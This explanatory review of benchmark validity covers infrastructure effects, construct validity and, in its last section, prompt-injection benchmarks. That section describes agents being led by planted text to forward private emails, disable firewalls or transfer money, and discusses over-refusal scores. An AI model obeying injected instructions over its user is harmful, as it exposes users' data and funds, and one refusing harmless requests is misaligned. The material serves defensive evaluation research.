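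Removing the limits reduced infrastructure failures by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, to 6 points above its level under the strictest limits. The extra memory was now helping the agent to solve tasks, for example by letting it install large packages. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science tools, which under tight limits uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours one way of working, which a benchmark's designers may not have intended to test for.

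The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by about 1.5 points. Anthropic has tested this rigorously only on its own models. It recommends that a benchmark state both the memory guaranteed to each container and the higher limit at which the system stops the container. It also recommends that readers be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

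Finally, a model's score can depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers short or rejected requests when they were busy. Amazon's service, reached through the intermediary OpenRouter, did not receive gpt-oss's reasoning effort setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

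Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it does not normally do, so careful evaluators will probably see smaller differences. Some differences may still be large. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most frameworks can use. Anyone who sees only the final score could mistake these faults for a lack of ability, but empty or truncated answers are easy to find in a log of individual responses.

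### What does not fit the format

A common interface gives every agent the same tasks, container and grader, which removes many accidental differences, but it can also change what a benchmark measures. Harbor's version of AIME lets agents use Python, although the competition bars calculators. On Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles, agents that could write code scored much higher than models that had to answer directly. Both versions are reasonable tests, but their scores are not comparable with those of models working without tools.

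The change is larger for MMAU, a benchmark of speech, music and everyday sounds. Harbor's port uses a separate model to convert the recordings to text so that agents that cannot process audio can be tested. Their scores depend partly on how accurately that model converts the audio. If an agent that can process music has to work from the text, its score does not reflect that ability.

The port of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, leaves out 3 of its 148 hardest tasks because their network or file requirements do not suit Harbor's containers.

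 Three tasks hardly affect the score, but omissions like these tend to remove whatever is most unusual about a benchmark.

Security benchmarks could lose more when they are ported to a standard interface. A format with an instruction, an environment and a set of tests suits an attack that is fixed in advance, such as a command planted in a file. An attacker who reads the agent's replies and changes tactics needs software that runs alongside the agent. Harbor can support such software, since GAIA2's port already uses an extra service for its simulated apps, but someone has to build it for each benchmark.

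Shi and colleagues ran 54 benchmarks but list only two under safety and security, CyberGym and StrongReject. StrongReject tests whether models refuse harmful requests disguised in 39 fixed ways. Neither benchmark tests prompt injection, which may reflect what contributors chose to port more than any limit of the format. Still, a company worried about prompt injection might learn more from a specialized benchmark in its original software, even if it has to connect each agent by hand.

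## Stating what the score should measure and gathering evidence for it

To test whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after, someone has to define that ability and then look for evidence that could count against the benchmark. Audits and parity checks do not compare the benchmark with that ability.

### Four steps, with an example

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI researchers released in 2021, is simple enough to show the procedure. The grader compares the model's final number with the correct one. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K to illustrate their checklist for benchmark developers, and the facts about it below come from them.

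1. Define the construct and what it excludes. For GSM8K, the construct could be the ability to read a short problem and work out which arithmetic steps solve it. Geometry, proofs and calculation with large numbers would fall outside it.
2. Say how the tasks represent the construct. GSM8K's creators had people write the problems from a varied set of starting prompts. This gives variety, but it does not give a random sample of the problems that children meet.
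3. State the claim that the score should support, and who will act on it.
4. List the steps of reasoning between the score and the claim, and collect evidence for each.

How a benchmark should be run depends partly on what the definition excludes. If calculation is outside the construct, every model needs a calculator, or arithmetic errors will lower the scores of models that reasoned correctly. The GSM8K paper used a calculator with its own model but did not make it part of the benchmark, so scores from different evaluators may not be comparable. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an arithmetic expression for the grader to evaluate.

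The creators also say that the problems are hard because they combine reading comprehension with logical reasoning. A wrong answer caused by misreading a problem correctly counts against a model if the construct includes both skills, but is a measurement error if the construct is reasoning alone.

For the third step, suppose a homework service wants a model to answer pupils' word problems without a teacher checking the answers. The service will accept this if the model gets at least 90% of the problems right. The claim is then that a high GSM8K score shows the model will meet that standard.

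### From a score to a decision

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) set out the reasoning that links a score to a claim like this one. He argued that people validate an interpretation or a use of test scores, and that calling the test itself "valid" makes little sense. They should write out the inferences that lead from the answers to the intended conclusion, then judge how plausible each one is. These inferences are usually scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. The results in the last column of the table are invented.

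| Inference | What it concludes about the model | Evidence to collect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | How many of these questions it answered correctly | Answers checked by hand | The grader recorded 93%. It had rejected some correct answers because of their format, and the true figure is 95%. |
| Generalization | How it would do on other questions of the same kind | New questions, written in the same way | 91% |
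| Extrapolation | How it would do on the questions that pupils send | A sample of real questions, with their spelling mistakes and missing details | 82% |
| Decision | Whether the service should stop checking its answers | The consequences of wrong answers, and the alternatives | 82% is below the required 90%, so teachers keep checking. |

The tests of graders in earlier sections supply evidence for the scoring inference, and error bars and reruns supply part of the evidence for generalization. *Generalization* has a narrower meaning here than in machine learning. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains that machine-learning researchers usually use the word for a property of a model, whereas in Kane's argument it concerns whether a result would hold under other test conditions. According to *Reflections on a framework for validation five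 years on* (2015), Kane called the set of tasks that a test could reasonably have included its "universe of generalisation". Pupils' real questions lie outside GSM8K's universe, so extending a score to them requires a separate inference.

Scores on GSM8K have not always generalized to new questions. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because they had seen the original ones in training. If a model has memorized answers, its score can correctly record how many benchmark questions it got right without predicting how well it will do on new ones.

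Strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for a failure in another. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) gives the example of an automated grader whose bias against some groups weakens the whole argument, however good the other evidence is. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to machine learning, observes that the breadth of the claim also matters. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but are more cautious about treating it as a measure of "logical reasoning".

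### Coverage of the domain

The most basic evidence is that the tasks cover the construct. A developer can list the parts of the domain, decide how much weight each deserves and count the tasks in each. *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for people who assess trainees, calls such a plan a test blueprint. Coverage is poor if a part of the domain has no tasks or if a minor part supplies half of them. If GSM8K had no problems about fractions, for example, a high score would be weak evidence that a model can help with fractions.

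Few developers choose tasks in a way that makes coverage easy to defend. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% used only readily available data, and 17.1% used random sampling for at least some tasks. Random sampling helps only if the list it draws from is complete, since a random sample of problems from one textbook misses whatever that textbook left out.

Reporting a single average also assumes that the tasks measure the same ability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends checking this with item factor analysis, a method for finding groups of questions that the same models tend to get right. If GSM8K's questions split into one group that depends on reading and another that depends on calculation, two models could have the same total for different reasons, and developers should report a separate score for each group.

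### Agreement with other measures

If two benchmarks measure the same construct, they should rank models in a similar order, which researchers call *convergent validity*. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they had grouped by the concept each is supposed to measure. They excluded eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of problems with answer formats. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated the rank correlation between the two model rankings.

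Scores on benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, were generally positively correlated. But among safety benchmarks labelled refusal, bias or safety detection, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a model that did well on one might do badly on another with the same label.

Disagreement between two benchmarks counts against at least one of them only if both are meant to measure the same construct. Two developers may mean different things by "bias", and both benchmarks may measure what their developers intended. Without precise definitions, nobody can tell whether a benchmark is faulty or measures a different concept. Low reliability can also produce a low correlation between the benchmarks' scores.

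*BenchBrowser* (2026) ruled out part of this last explanation in its own data. It ranked models on questions retrieved for a particular use, then compared that ranking with the one from a full test set for the same use. The rankings often disagreed, and for some uses they were almost unrelated. But equally small subsets of the full test set ranked the models consistently, so the small number of questions did not cause the disagreement.

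Agreement can also be misleading, because two benchmarks may share a method as well as a construct. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks that each test for both racial and gender bias, and found that the racial and gender scores from one benchmark agreed more closely than the gender scores from two different benchmarks. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. Two benchmarks that both use a language model as the grader may agree partly because such graders give higher scores to the same style of answer. Agreement between benchmarks with different formats is therefore better evidence that they measure the same construct.

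### Separation from other abilities

A measure should also correlate less with measures of different constructs than with measures of the same construct, which is called *discriminant validity*. In the study by Desai and colleagues, reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another. Even if the two kinds of benchmark contain very different questions, these results give little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities of the models studied.

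The same study found a more worrying case in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. A typical question mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that it can't be determined from the text. A biased model may pick the man, but an unbiased model that reasons poorly may also pick him. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

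Some benchmarks pass the same test. OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal (the tendency to reject harmless requests), correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any of the three capabilities that Desai and colleagues tried. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer who reported only a refusal score could therefore make a model look safer by making it refuse more of everything.

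An invented example shows how general ability can account for a safety score's apparent success. Suppose researchers measure three things for each of many models: its score on a safety benchmark (*x*), how safely it behaves in use (*y*), and its general ability (*z*). The safety score has a correlation of 0.6 with safe behaviour and 0.8 with general ability, and general ability has a correlation of 0.7 with safe behaviour.

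If general ability were the only connection between the safety score and safe behaviour, their correlation would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The observed 0.6 is barely higher. The *partial correlation* measures the relationship that remains after removing the part of each that general ability predicts:

*r*<sub>xy·z</sub> = (*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xz</sub>*r*<sub>yz</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>xz</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>yz</sub>²))

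= (0.6 − 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.51) ≈ 0.09.

Among models of similar general ability, then, the safety score barely predicts which ones behave safely. General ability alone accounts for 49% of the variance in safe behaviour, and adding the safety score raises this to only 49.4%. If the safety score's correlation with general ability were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the partial correlation would be about 0.40, and the benchmark would provide useful information beyond general ability.

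With 53 models, the 95% interval for the estimate of 0.09 would run from about −0.18 to 0.36, so the data could not rule out a moderate relationship. Random error in the ability scores also makes the formula remove too little of ability's influence. If a fifth of the variance in those scores were noise, correcting for it would change the estimate from 0.09 to about −0.36.

Whether to remove the effect of general ability from safety scores depends on the definition of safety. A more capable model may behave more safely because it understands its instructions better. If safety includes that kind of competence, removing general ability discards part of the construct. If safety means a disposition to avoid harm, general ability is a rival explanation for the scores that benchmark developers have to rule out. Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from their own comparisons but suggest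 doing so in future work.

### Prediction of later behaviour

A benchmark that predicts something its users care about has direct evidence for the extrapolation inference. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models forecast the effects of changes to a company. It compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on forecasting the results of changes that real companies had made, and found a rank correlation of 0.92.

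The benchmark identified the better forecaster in 89% of pairs of models. Ranking the models by price did so in 67% of pairs, and a popular leaderboard based on users' votes did so in 60% of the pairs it covered. Price is a useful control because better models tend to cost more. If price had identified the better forecaster as often as the benchmark did, the correlation of 0.92 would have been poor evidence for the benchmark.

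The result still depends on a few cases. Without two changes at American banks, the correlation falls to 0.73. The evidence that the 12 models differ at all in forecasting real changes is also weak (*p* = 0.07), and a ranking of models that barely differ could easily change with new cases. *RehearsalBench* set its criteria for agreement in advance, which at least prevents its developers from choosing a favourable test afterwards.

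A low correlation with reliably measured later behaviour would be evidence against a benchmark, as would a correlation that disappears after controlling for a predictor that is easier to measure. For safety benchmarks, later behaviour is hard to measure because serious failures are rare and companies may not report them.

### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often developers present any of this evidence. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. The 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

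| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Those definitions that are contested | 47.8% |
| Papers that offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Papers that compare the benchmark with others of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Papers that use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Together, the first two figures imply that only about 41% of the papers give a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is still useful because it shows readers which meaning the developer chose. The 53.4% may overstate how much good evidence exists, because it includes papers that merely argue that their tasks are realistic.

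Two reviewers read each paper in a random sample of 46, and their average Brennan–Prediger kappa was 0.524. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. Judging whether a definition is contested is difficult, so the review's exact percentages deserve some caution. The low figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable, because a reader can usually see whether a paper reports any. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

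### Estimating validity from many scores at once

Researchers can look for a few underlying abilities that explain a large table of scores, instead of checking benchmarks in pairs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) compared ways of finding such abilities, using the results of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

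The usual method, factor analysis, treats each score as a weighted sum of hidden abilities plus an error specific to that test:

scores = weights × abilities + error.

It is convergent evidence if two mathematics tests have large weights on the same ability, and discriminant evidence if a geography test has a small weight on it. But larger models tend to do better on everything, and Kearns suspected that the general ability earlier researchers had identified was largely a stand-in for size. His "structured capabilities model" therefore lets each ability depend on the number of parameters in the AI model. It also assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability grows, since they cannot go below the level of guessing or above 100%.

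Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant ability, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. In the new model, three abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns says the dominant ability disappeared because the new model includes size. His results suggest another cause, because a version with the S-shaped curve but without size found nearly the same three abilities (41%, 37% and 14%). Including size improved two measures of fit that penalise complexity, but made the standard measures slightly worse.

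Kearns then tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a group of questions left out of the analysis. For each of the 19 groups, he fitted the prediction to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and tested it on the highest-scoring 20%. The new statistical model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, and did better on 12 of the 19 groups. The difference was not statistically significant in an unpaired test (*p* = 0.637), and a paired test on his published figures is also inconclusive (*p* of about 0.18). A single group of questions accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error.

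The method is a promising way to find out which tests belong together, but it is too early to say that it measures their validity. All 19 groups are multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, so some of what they share may come from the format. Kearns also named the abilities after seeing which tests had large weights on each one. A stronger test would be to predict which new benchmarks should depend on each ability, including some benchmarks with a different format.

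### What "valid" should mean

Researchers may agree on all of this evidence and still disagree about what it is evidence for. [Cronbach and Meehl](#) based validity on a network of relations.

A theory of a construct predicts how it should relate to other things, and test scores that match those predictions are evidence that the test measures the construct. This approach suits personality research, which has theories to test. AI researchers have few comparable theories, and nobody has established how a language model's reasoning should relate to its knowledge.

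The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, so a network of correlations is not enough. In the invented example above, the safety score correlates with safe behaviour, but general ability may cause both. A researcher who takes this view would want an experiment, such as training a model to be more willing to cause harm without changing its general ability, then checking whether its safety score falls. Developers can run such experiments on AI models far more easily than psychologists can on people.

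Samuel Messick, another psychologist, extended validity to the actions that people base on test scores. Suppose a school uses a readiness test to decide which children should wait a year before starting. Even if the test predicts later grades, the school still needs evidence that low-scoring children do better if they wait. Similarly, a company that delays models with low safety scores would need evidence that the delays reduce harm.

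Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this uses one word for two incompatible concerns. Showing what a score means and justifying a particular use of it require different methods. Keeping them apart seems sensible for benchmarks, because many users can share evidence about meaning, while each must justify its own decision. Kane's decision inference is a convenient place for that justification.

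### Rankings as a defence of benchmarks

A benchmark might be useful even if its scores are poor measurements. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He defends them as tools for ranking models. A score depends on many accidental details of the test, such as how hard its questions are. If those details affect all models similarly, the better model will still score higher. That ranking is all researchers need when choosing which of two methods to build on.

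The best-known evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. They collected images from the same sources and followed the original selection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

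Yet the order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model came third on the new test set, the fourth came first, and those ranked 21st, 30th and 64th kept their places. A straight line described the relationship between the two accuracies well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

Recht and colleagues used the slope to investigate why accuracy had fallen. Researchers had tuned their models against the original test images for years, so later models might have learned the peculiarities of those images. If so, gains on the original test set should have come with smaller gains on the new one. Instead, each additional point on the original set came with 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they chose only the easiest candidates for the new test set, accuracies returned almost exactly to their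 original levels.

More recent studies have found similar stability elsewhere. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 models on sorting artificial library records by subject, and their order was similar on two collections of real records. *STRABLE* (2026) adds a statistical argument for benchmarks that draw their datasets independently from the same population. Each benchmark has its own sampling error, so two of them should agree with each other less than either agrees with the true ranking. Their agreement is therefore a lower bound on each ranking's accuracy. The argument does not cover flaws that both benchmarks share, such as a grader that rewards long answers.

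Rankings of language models may be less reliable than those of the image classifiers, most of which learned from the same training images. Language models learn from different collections of text, some of which may include the test questions. Rankings also become uninformative when the leading models score almost the same. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study that found high or very high saturation of this kind in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

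Benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and bias may also rank models in much the same order because they all reflect general ability. If so, their agreement would not show whether the bias benchmark measures bias. The defence that rankings are stable is weakest for safety benchmarks, because Desai and colleagues found that those with the same label often rank models differently.

Even a perfect ranking cannot show whether a model is safe enough to release, because the safest of ten models may still be too dangerous. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critical publications, notes that people increasingly rely on benchmarks for assurances about safety. The European Union's AI Act, as Kearns points out, lists benchmarks among the tools for judging whether a general-purpose model has the "high impact capabilities" that bring extra obligations. That judgement depends on the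 model's level of capability, whatever its rank.

Recht and colleagues' results show that a threshold can fail badly even when the ranking of models holds. If a regulator had required 75% accuracy on ImageNet, at least 30 of the models would have passed on the original test set, but none would have passed on the new one, where the best reached 72.2%. Scores on the two sets are related so regularly that the regulator could convert the threshold to about 63%, but only with results from both sets. To set a threshold on a safety benchmark, a regulator would likewise need data on how models with different scores behave in use.

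## Judging whether benchmark attacks resemble real threats

Anyone who sets a threshold on an attack benchmark has to know what kind of attacker the benchmark represents. If an agent resists 95% of the attacks, the other 5% might be tricks that nobody outside a laboratory would try, or they might be the ones that criminals already use. Even if a benchmark delivers every attack and scores it correctly, the attacks may not resemble real threats.

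### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines a threat model as a description of who the attackers are, what they want, what they can access, and what the system trusts without checking. A benchmark's threat model should also cover the attacker's budget and ability to adapt the attack after seeing how the defence responds.

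Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge of the model in three levels. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds partial knowledge, such as the agent's instructions or its list of tools. White-box access includes the model's weights. An attacker may also have access unrelated to the model, such as the ability to publish a web page that the agent will read or to write to the agent's memory. The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker who can send a thousand emails is much more likely to succeed at least once than an attacker who can send only one.

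*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that help run computer networks. The attacker can write text in support tickets, alerts and logs, but cannot alter the official records of approved changes, the agent's list of tools or the software that checks its actions. Agents took an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attacks without a defence, and in none when a program compared each proposed change with the approval records.

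That zero follows largely from the threat model, which assumes that an attacker cannot alter the approval records and so cannot make an unapproved change match them. The assumption is explicit, so a network operator can judge whether the result applies to their own network. It does not apply if the staff who write tickets can also edit approvals.

Many benchmarks are harder to interpret. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks and found inconsistent threat models. They also ranked twelve models on four of the benchmarks and measured the agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings match. *W* was 0.10, lower than the average of 0.25 for four random rankings. The four benchmarks cover three kinds of risk, so the rankings may disagree partly because the benchmarks measure different things.

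The complaint that researchers assume unrealistic attackers is older than AI agents. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that many papers on fooling image classifiers studied tiny changes to a picture without naming an attacker who would have to keep the changes tiny. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can cover the sign. Apruzzese and colleagues made a related complaint in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), that attackers often prefer cheap and simple methods to the mathematical ones researchers study.

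### Three claims that one success rate might support

Suppose attacks on an email agent succeed in 2% of a benchmark's scenarios. Readers might take this number as support for any of three claims, and each claim needs different attacks to support it.

| Claim | Attacks that would support it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attackers rarely succeed. | A sample of what people really send to similar agents, with common attacks appearing more often than rare ones |
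| A capable attacker rarely succeeds. | Attacks by skilled people or optimizing software, with knowledge of the defence, a stated budget and the chance to revise |
| No attacker within the threat model can do better than 2%. | No set of tests is enough. This needs an argument from the system's design that covers every attack the threat model allows. |

A fixed list of prewritten attacks does not match any of these rows. Researchers tend to choose attacks for variety or convenience, so the list is not a sample of what criminals send. The attacks do not adapt to the defence, and they are a tiny fraction of what an attacker could write. The list is still useful as a minimum test, because a defence that fails against published attacks will fail against anyone who looks them up.

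### A simple filter and four benchmarks

In October 2025, a simple defence passed this minimum test almost perfectly. *Indirect Prompt Injections*, by Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, tested two filters on four public benchmarks. The more effective one, the Sanitizer, is a language model that reads whatever a tool returns, such as an email or a web page, and removes suspected instructions before the agent sees the text. It used the same prompt for every benchmark. The results below are for agents built on GPT-4o. τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so the researchers added attacks designed to steal data.

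| Benchmark | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with the Sanitizer | Users' tasks completed when there is no attack, without and with the Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% | 83.0%, 74.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8%, 64.3% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | Not measured |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 3.8% | 0% | Not measured |
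| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0% | 51.7%, 59.1% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe this as perfect security on all four benchmarks, which is too strong because 16.3% of attacks still succeeded on Agent Security Bench. They say this is because some of that benchmark's attack tools do something harmless. The filter does not remove the harmless text, but the benchmark counts any call to one of these tools as a successful attack. This resembles the scoring by tool name that Shaw found elsewhere, so part of the 16.3% is probably due to a fault in the grader.

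AgentDojo results offer little help in choosing between the Sanitizer and four earlier defences, because their attack success rates all fall between 0% and 1.3%. Like the Sanitizer, one of the earlier defences, PromptArmor, uses a language model to remove injected instructions, and its published rate on AgentDojo is 0.5%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then tried a harder series of attacks on one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, starting with standard attacks and ending with ones adapted to the defence. The series succeeded in 75.5% of cases against PromptArmor and 30% against the Sanitizer.

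The same researchers designed both the harder attacks and the winning defence, so the size of the gap needs independent confirmation. But the result fits a wider pattern in which adaptive attacks have defeated defences that looked strong against fixed attacks.

The researchers also found faults in how the benchmarks measure whether an agent remains useful. In some AgentDojo scenarios, the planted instruction replaced information that the user's task depended on, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could complete the task. Some graders failed an agent for sending another message in addition to the correct one. After both faults were fixed, the share of tasks that an undefended agent completed under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

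InjecAgent does not measure usefulness, so a filter that deleted everything would get a perfect score. On τ-bench, an injection detector also reduced attack success to 0%, but with no attack present the agent completed only 7% of users' tasks, compared with 52% without the detector. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench and use a corrected version of AgentDojo.

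### Attacks that the benchmarks leave out

Near-perfect scores are less surprising when the attacks have a lot in common. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews five prompt-injection benchmarks, including AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent. All five build their attacks from fixed templates. Of the 37 papers on attacks in the survey, 14 instead use software to search for wording that works.

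How much this gap matters depends on which attackers the claim covers. If most criminals copy a published template, which may be true given Apruzzese and colleagues' argument, templates could fairly represent ordinary attackers, though they are a poor guide to what capable ones do.

The survey also criticizes the benchmarks' tasks. The user's request usually specifies everything the agent should do, so a defence can make the agent ignore all other instructions without stopping it from completing the task. In real work, users often ask an agent to follow a project's setup guide or to choose its next step based on a file's contents. By the survey's count, 34 of 41 published defences cannot handle such tasks.

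Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark of these tasks, and used it to test eight defences with a small OpenAI model. The best defences almost always stopped attacks that made the agent use an unauthorized tool. They did much worse against attacks that changed a detail of an authorized action, such as the account number for a payment. Progent, one of the strictest defences, also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed to below 30%.

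*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) maps the gaps in more detail. It labels the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties, each with two options. For five of the properties, most benchmarks concentrate on one option.

| Property | Usual option | Rarer option |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The user could see the instruction. | It is hidden from the user. |
| Number of parts | One text contains the whole attack. | The attack is spread over several texts. |
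| Readability | A person could understand it at once. | Someone would have to translate or decode it. |
| Condition | It applies immediately. | It waits for a particular request or event. |
| Lasting effect | It affects only the current session. | It changes the agent's memory or settings. |

The other four properties are whether the system trusts the source of the text, whether the attack concerns the same topic as the user's task, whether it adds an action or only changes the content of an existing one, and whether it leaves the user's task intact.

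Nine properties with two options each give 2⁹ = 512 possible kinds of attack, too many to cover one by one, so Chang and colleagues look at two properties at a time. There are 36 pairs of properties and four combinations of options for each pair, or 144 combinations in total. The nine benchmarks together miss 19 of these (13%), including 15 of the 36 that combine two less common options. These figures measure the variety of the tests, not the share of real attacks they miss, because nobody knows how often criminals use each combination. Most evaluators run only one or two of the nine benchmarks, so their coverage will be worse.

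Chang and colleagues tested whether the gaps affect results by pairing each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office suite with a randomly chosen attack. None of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, with or without any of four added defences, or against a separate model trained to resist injections. The researchers then had a language model write a variant of each case that takes effect only when a condition is met, stays on the user's topic and changes content instead of adding actions.

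Seven of the 40 variants succeeded against Luna without a defence. With a defence, the number was one for CaMeL, three for PromptArmor, three for a small detection model and eight for MELON. Seven succeeded against the specially trained model.

These counts are too small to rank most of the defences. Seven successes in 40 cases has a 95% interval of about 9% to 32%, and three successes has one of about 3% to 20%. Chang and colleagues also chose Luna partly because it resisted all the original attacks, so the zeros partly reflect that choice. However, the experiment shows that a perfect score on 40 AgentDojo cases is poor evidence of resistance to a different kind of attack on the same tasks.

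### Competitions, live accounts and documented attacks

Developers have tried to make attack benchmarks more realistic in several ways, and each improves a different part of the threat model.

WASP makes the agent's work more realistic by testing web-browsing agents from the user's request to the final result. Its attacks are simple injections written by people. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports that these attacks diverted agents from the user's goal in 17 to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%.

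Either figure could be called an attack success rate. If the threat is theft, the lower one better reflects the harm, because a thief gains nothing from an agent that starts to help and then gets stuck. If the attacker only wants to disrupt the user's work, diverting the agent may be enough. The gap could also be temporary, because an agent that obeys the attacker but lacks the skill to finish will become more dangerous as its skill improves, even if it is no more willing to obey.

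LLMail-Inject uses more realistic attackers. Its attacks come from a public competition in which people tried to inject instructions into an email assistant and could adapt to its defences. The competition produced 208,095 different attacks, according to Chang and colleagues, so it is good evidence of what persistent and inventive people can do. But the attacks cover only four scenarios, so they vary far more in wording than in goals or settings. Contestants also differ from criminals, who may face arrest and don't receive a description of the target. The share of entries that succeeded would be hard to interpret, since one person may submit a hundred failed drafts before one that works.

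Another competition drew 1.8 million submissions, which its organizers used to build the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. They keep most of the attacks private to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to the test, so outsiders cannot check how well the attacks match their own threat model.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tests attacks in a realistic environment. The researchers installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run with access to their own email, files and chat accounts, on a virtual machine connected to the internet. They gave it real test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacks aim at five goals, including forwarding a summary of private emails, switching off the firewall and transferring money. An attack counts as successful only if the attacker's planted text influenced the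 agent and the attack achieved its goal. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded, and the researchers also checked evidence such as sent emails and transaction records.

The 169 attacks succeeded in 10.7 to 29.6% of cases, depending on the model. The results varied much more by channel.

| Channel | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
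| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| File on the machine | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Public web post | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Zhao and colleagues examined OpenClaw's code and found that it passed group chat messages to the model with the label it uses for the user's own requests. This mislabelling probably explains much of the 100% figure for group chat, and a simulation that labelled the messages correctly would not have revealed it. The figure is therefore mainly a result about OpenClaw and may not apply to the same models in other software.

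LivePI is less realistic in other respects. Most of its attacks come from ten fixed templates, and none adapts to the defence. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, and that a test on controlled accounts cannot replace measurements of agents in use at different organizations. They also built a defence that stopped every attack on the one model they tested it with, but they tailored its rules to LivePI's attacks and do not claim it protects against others.

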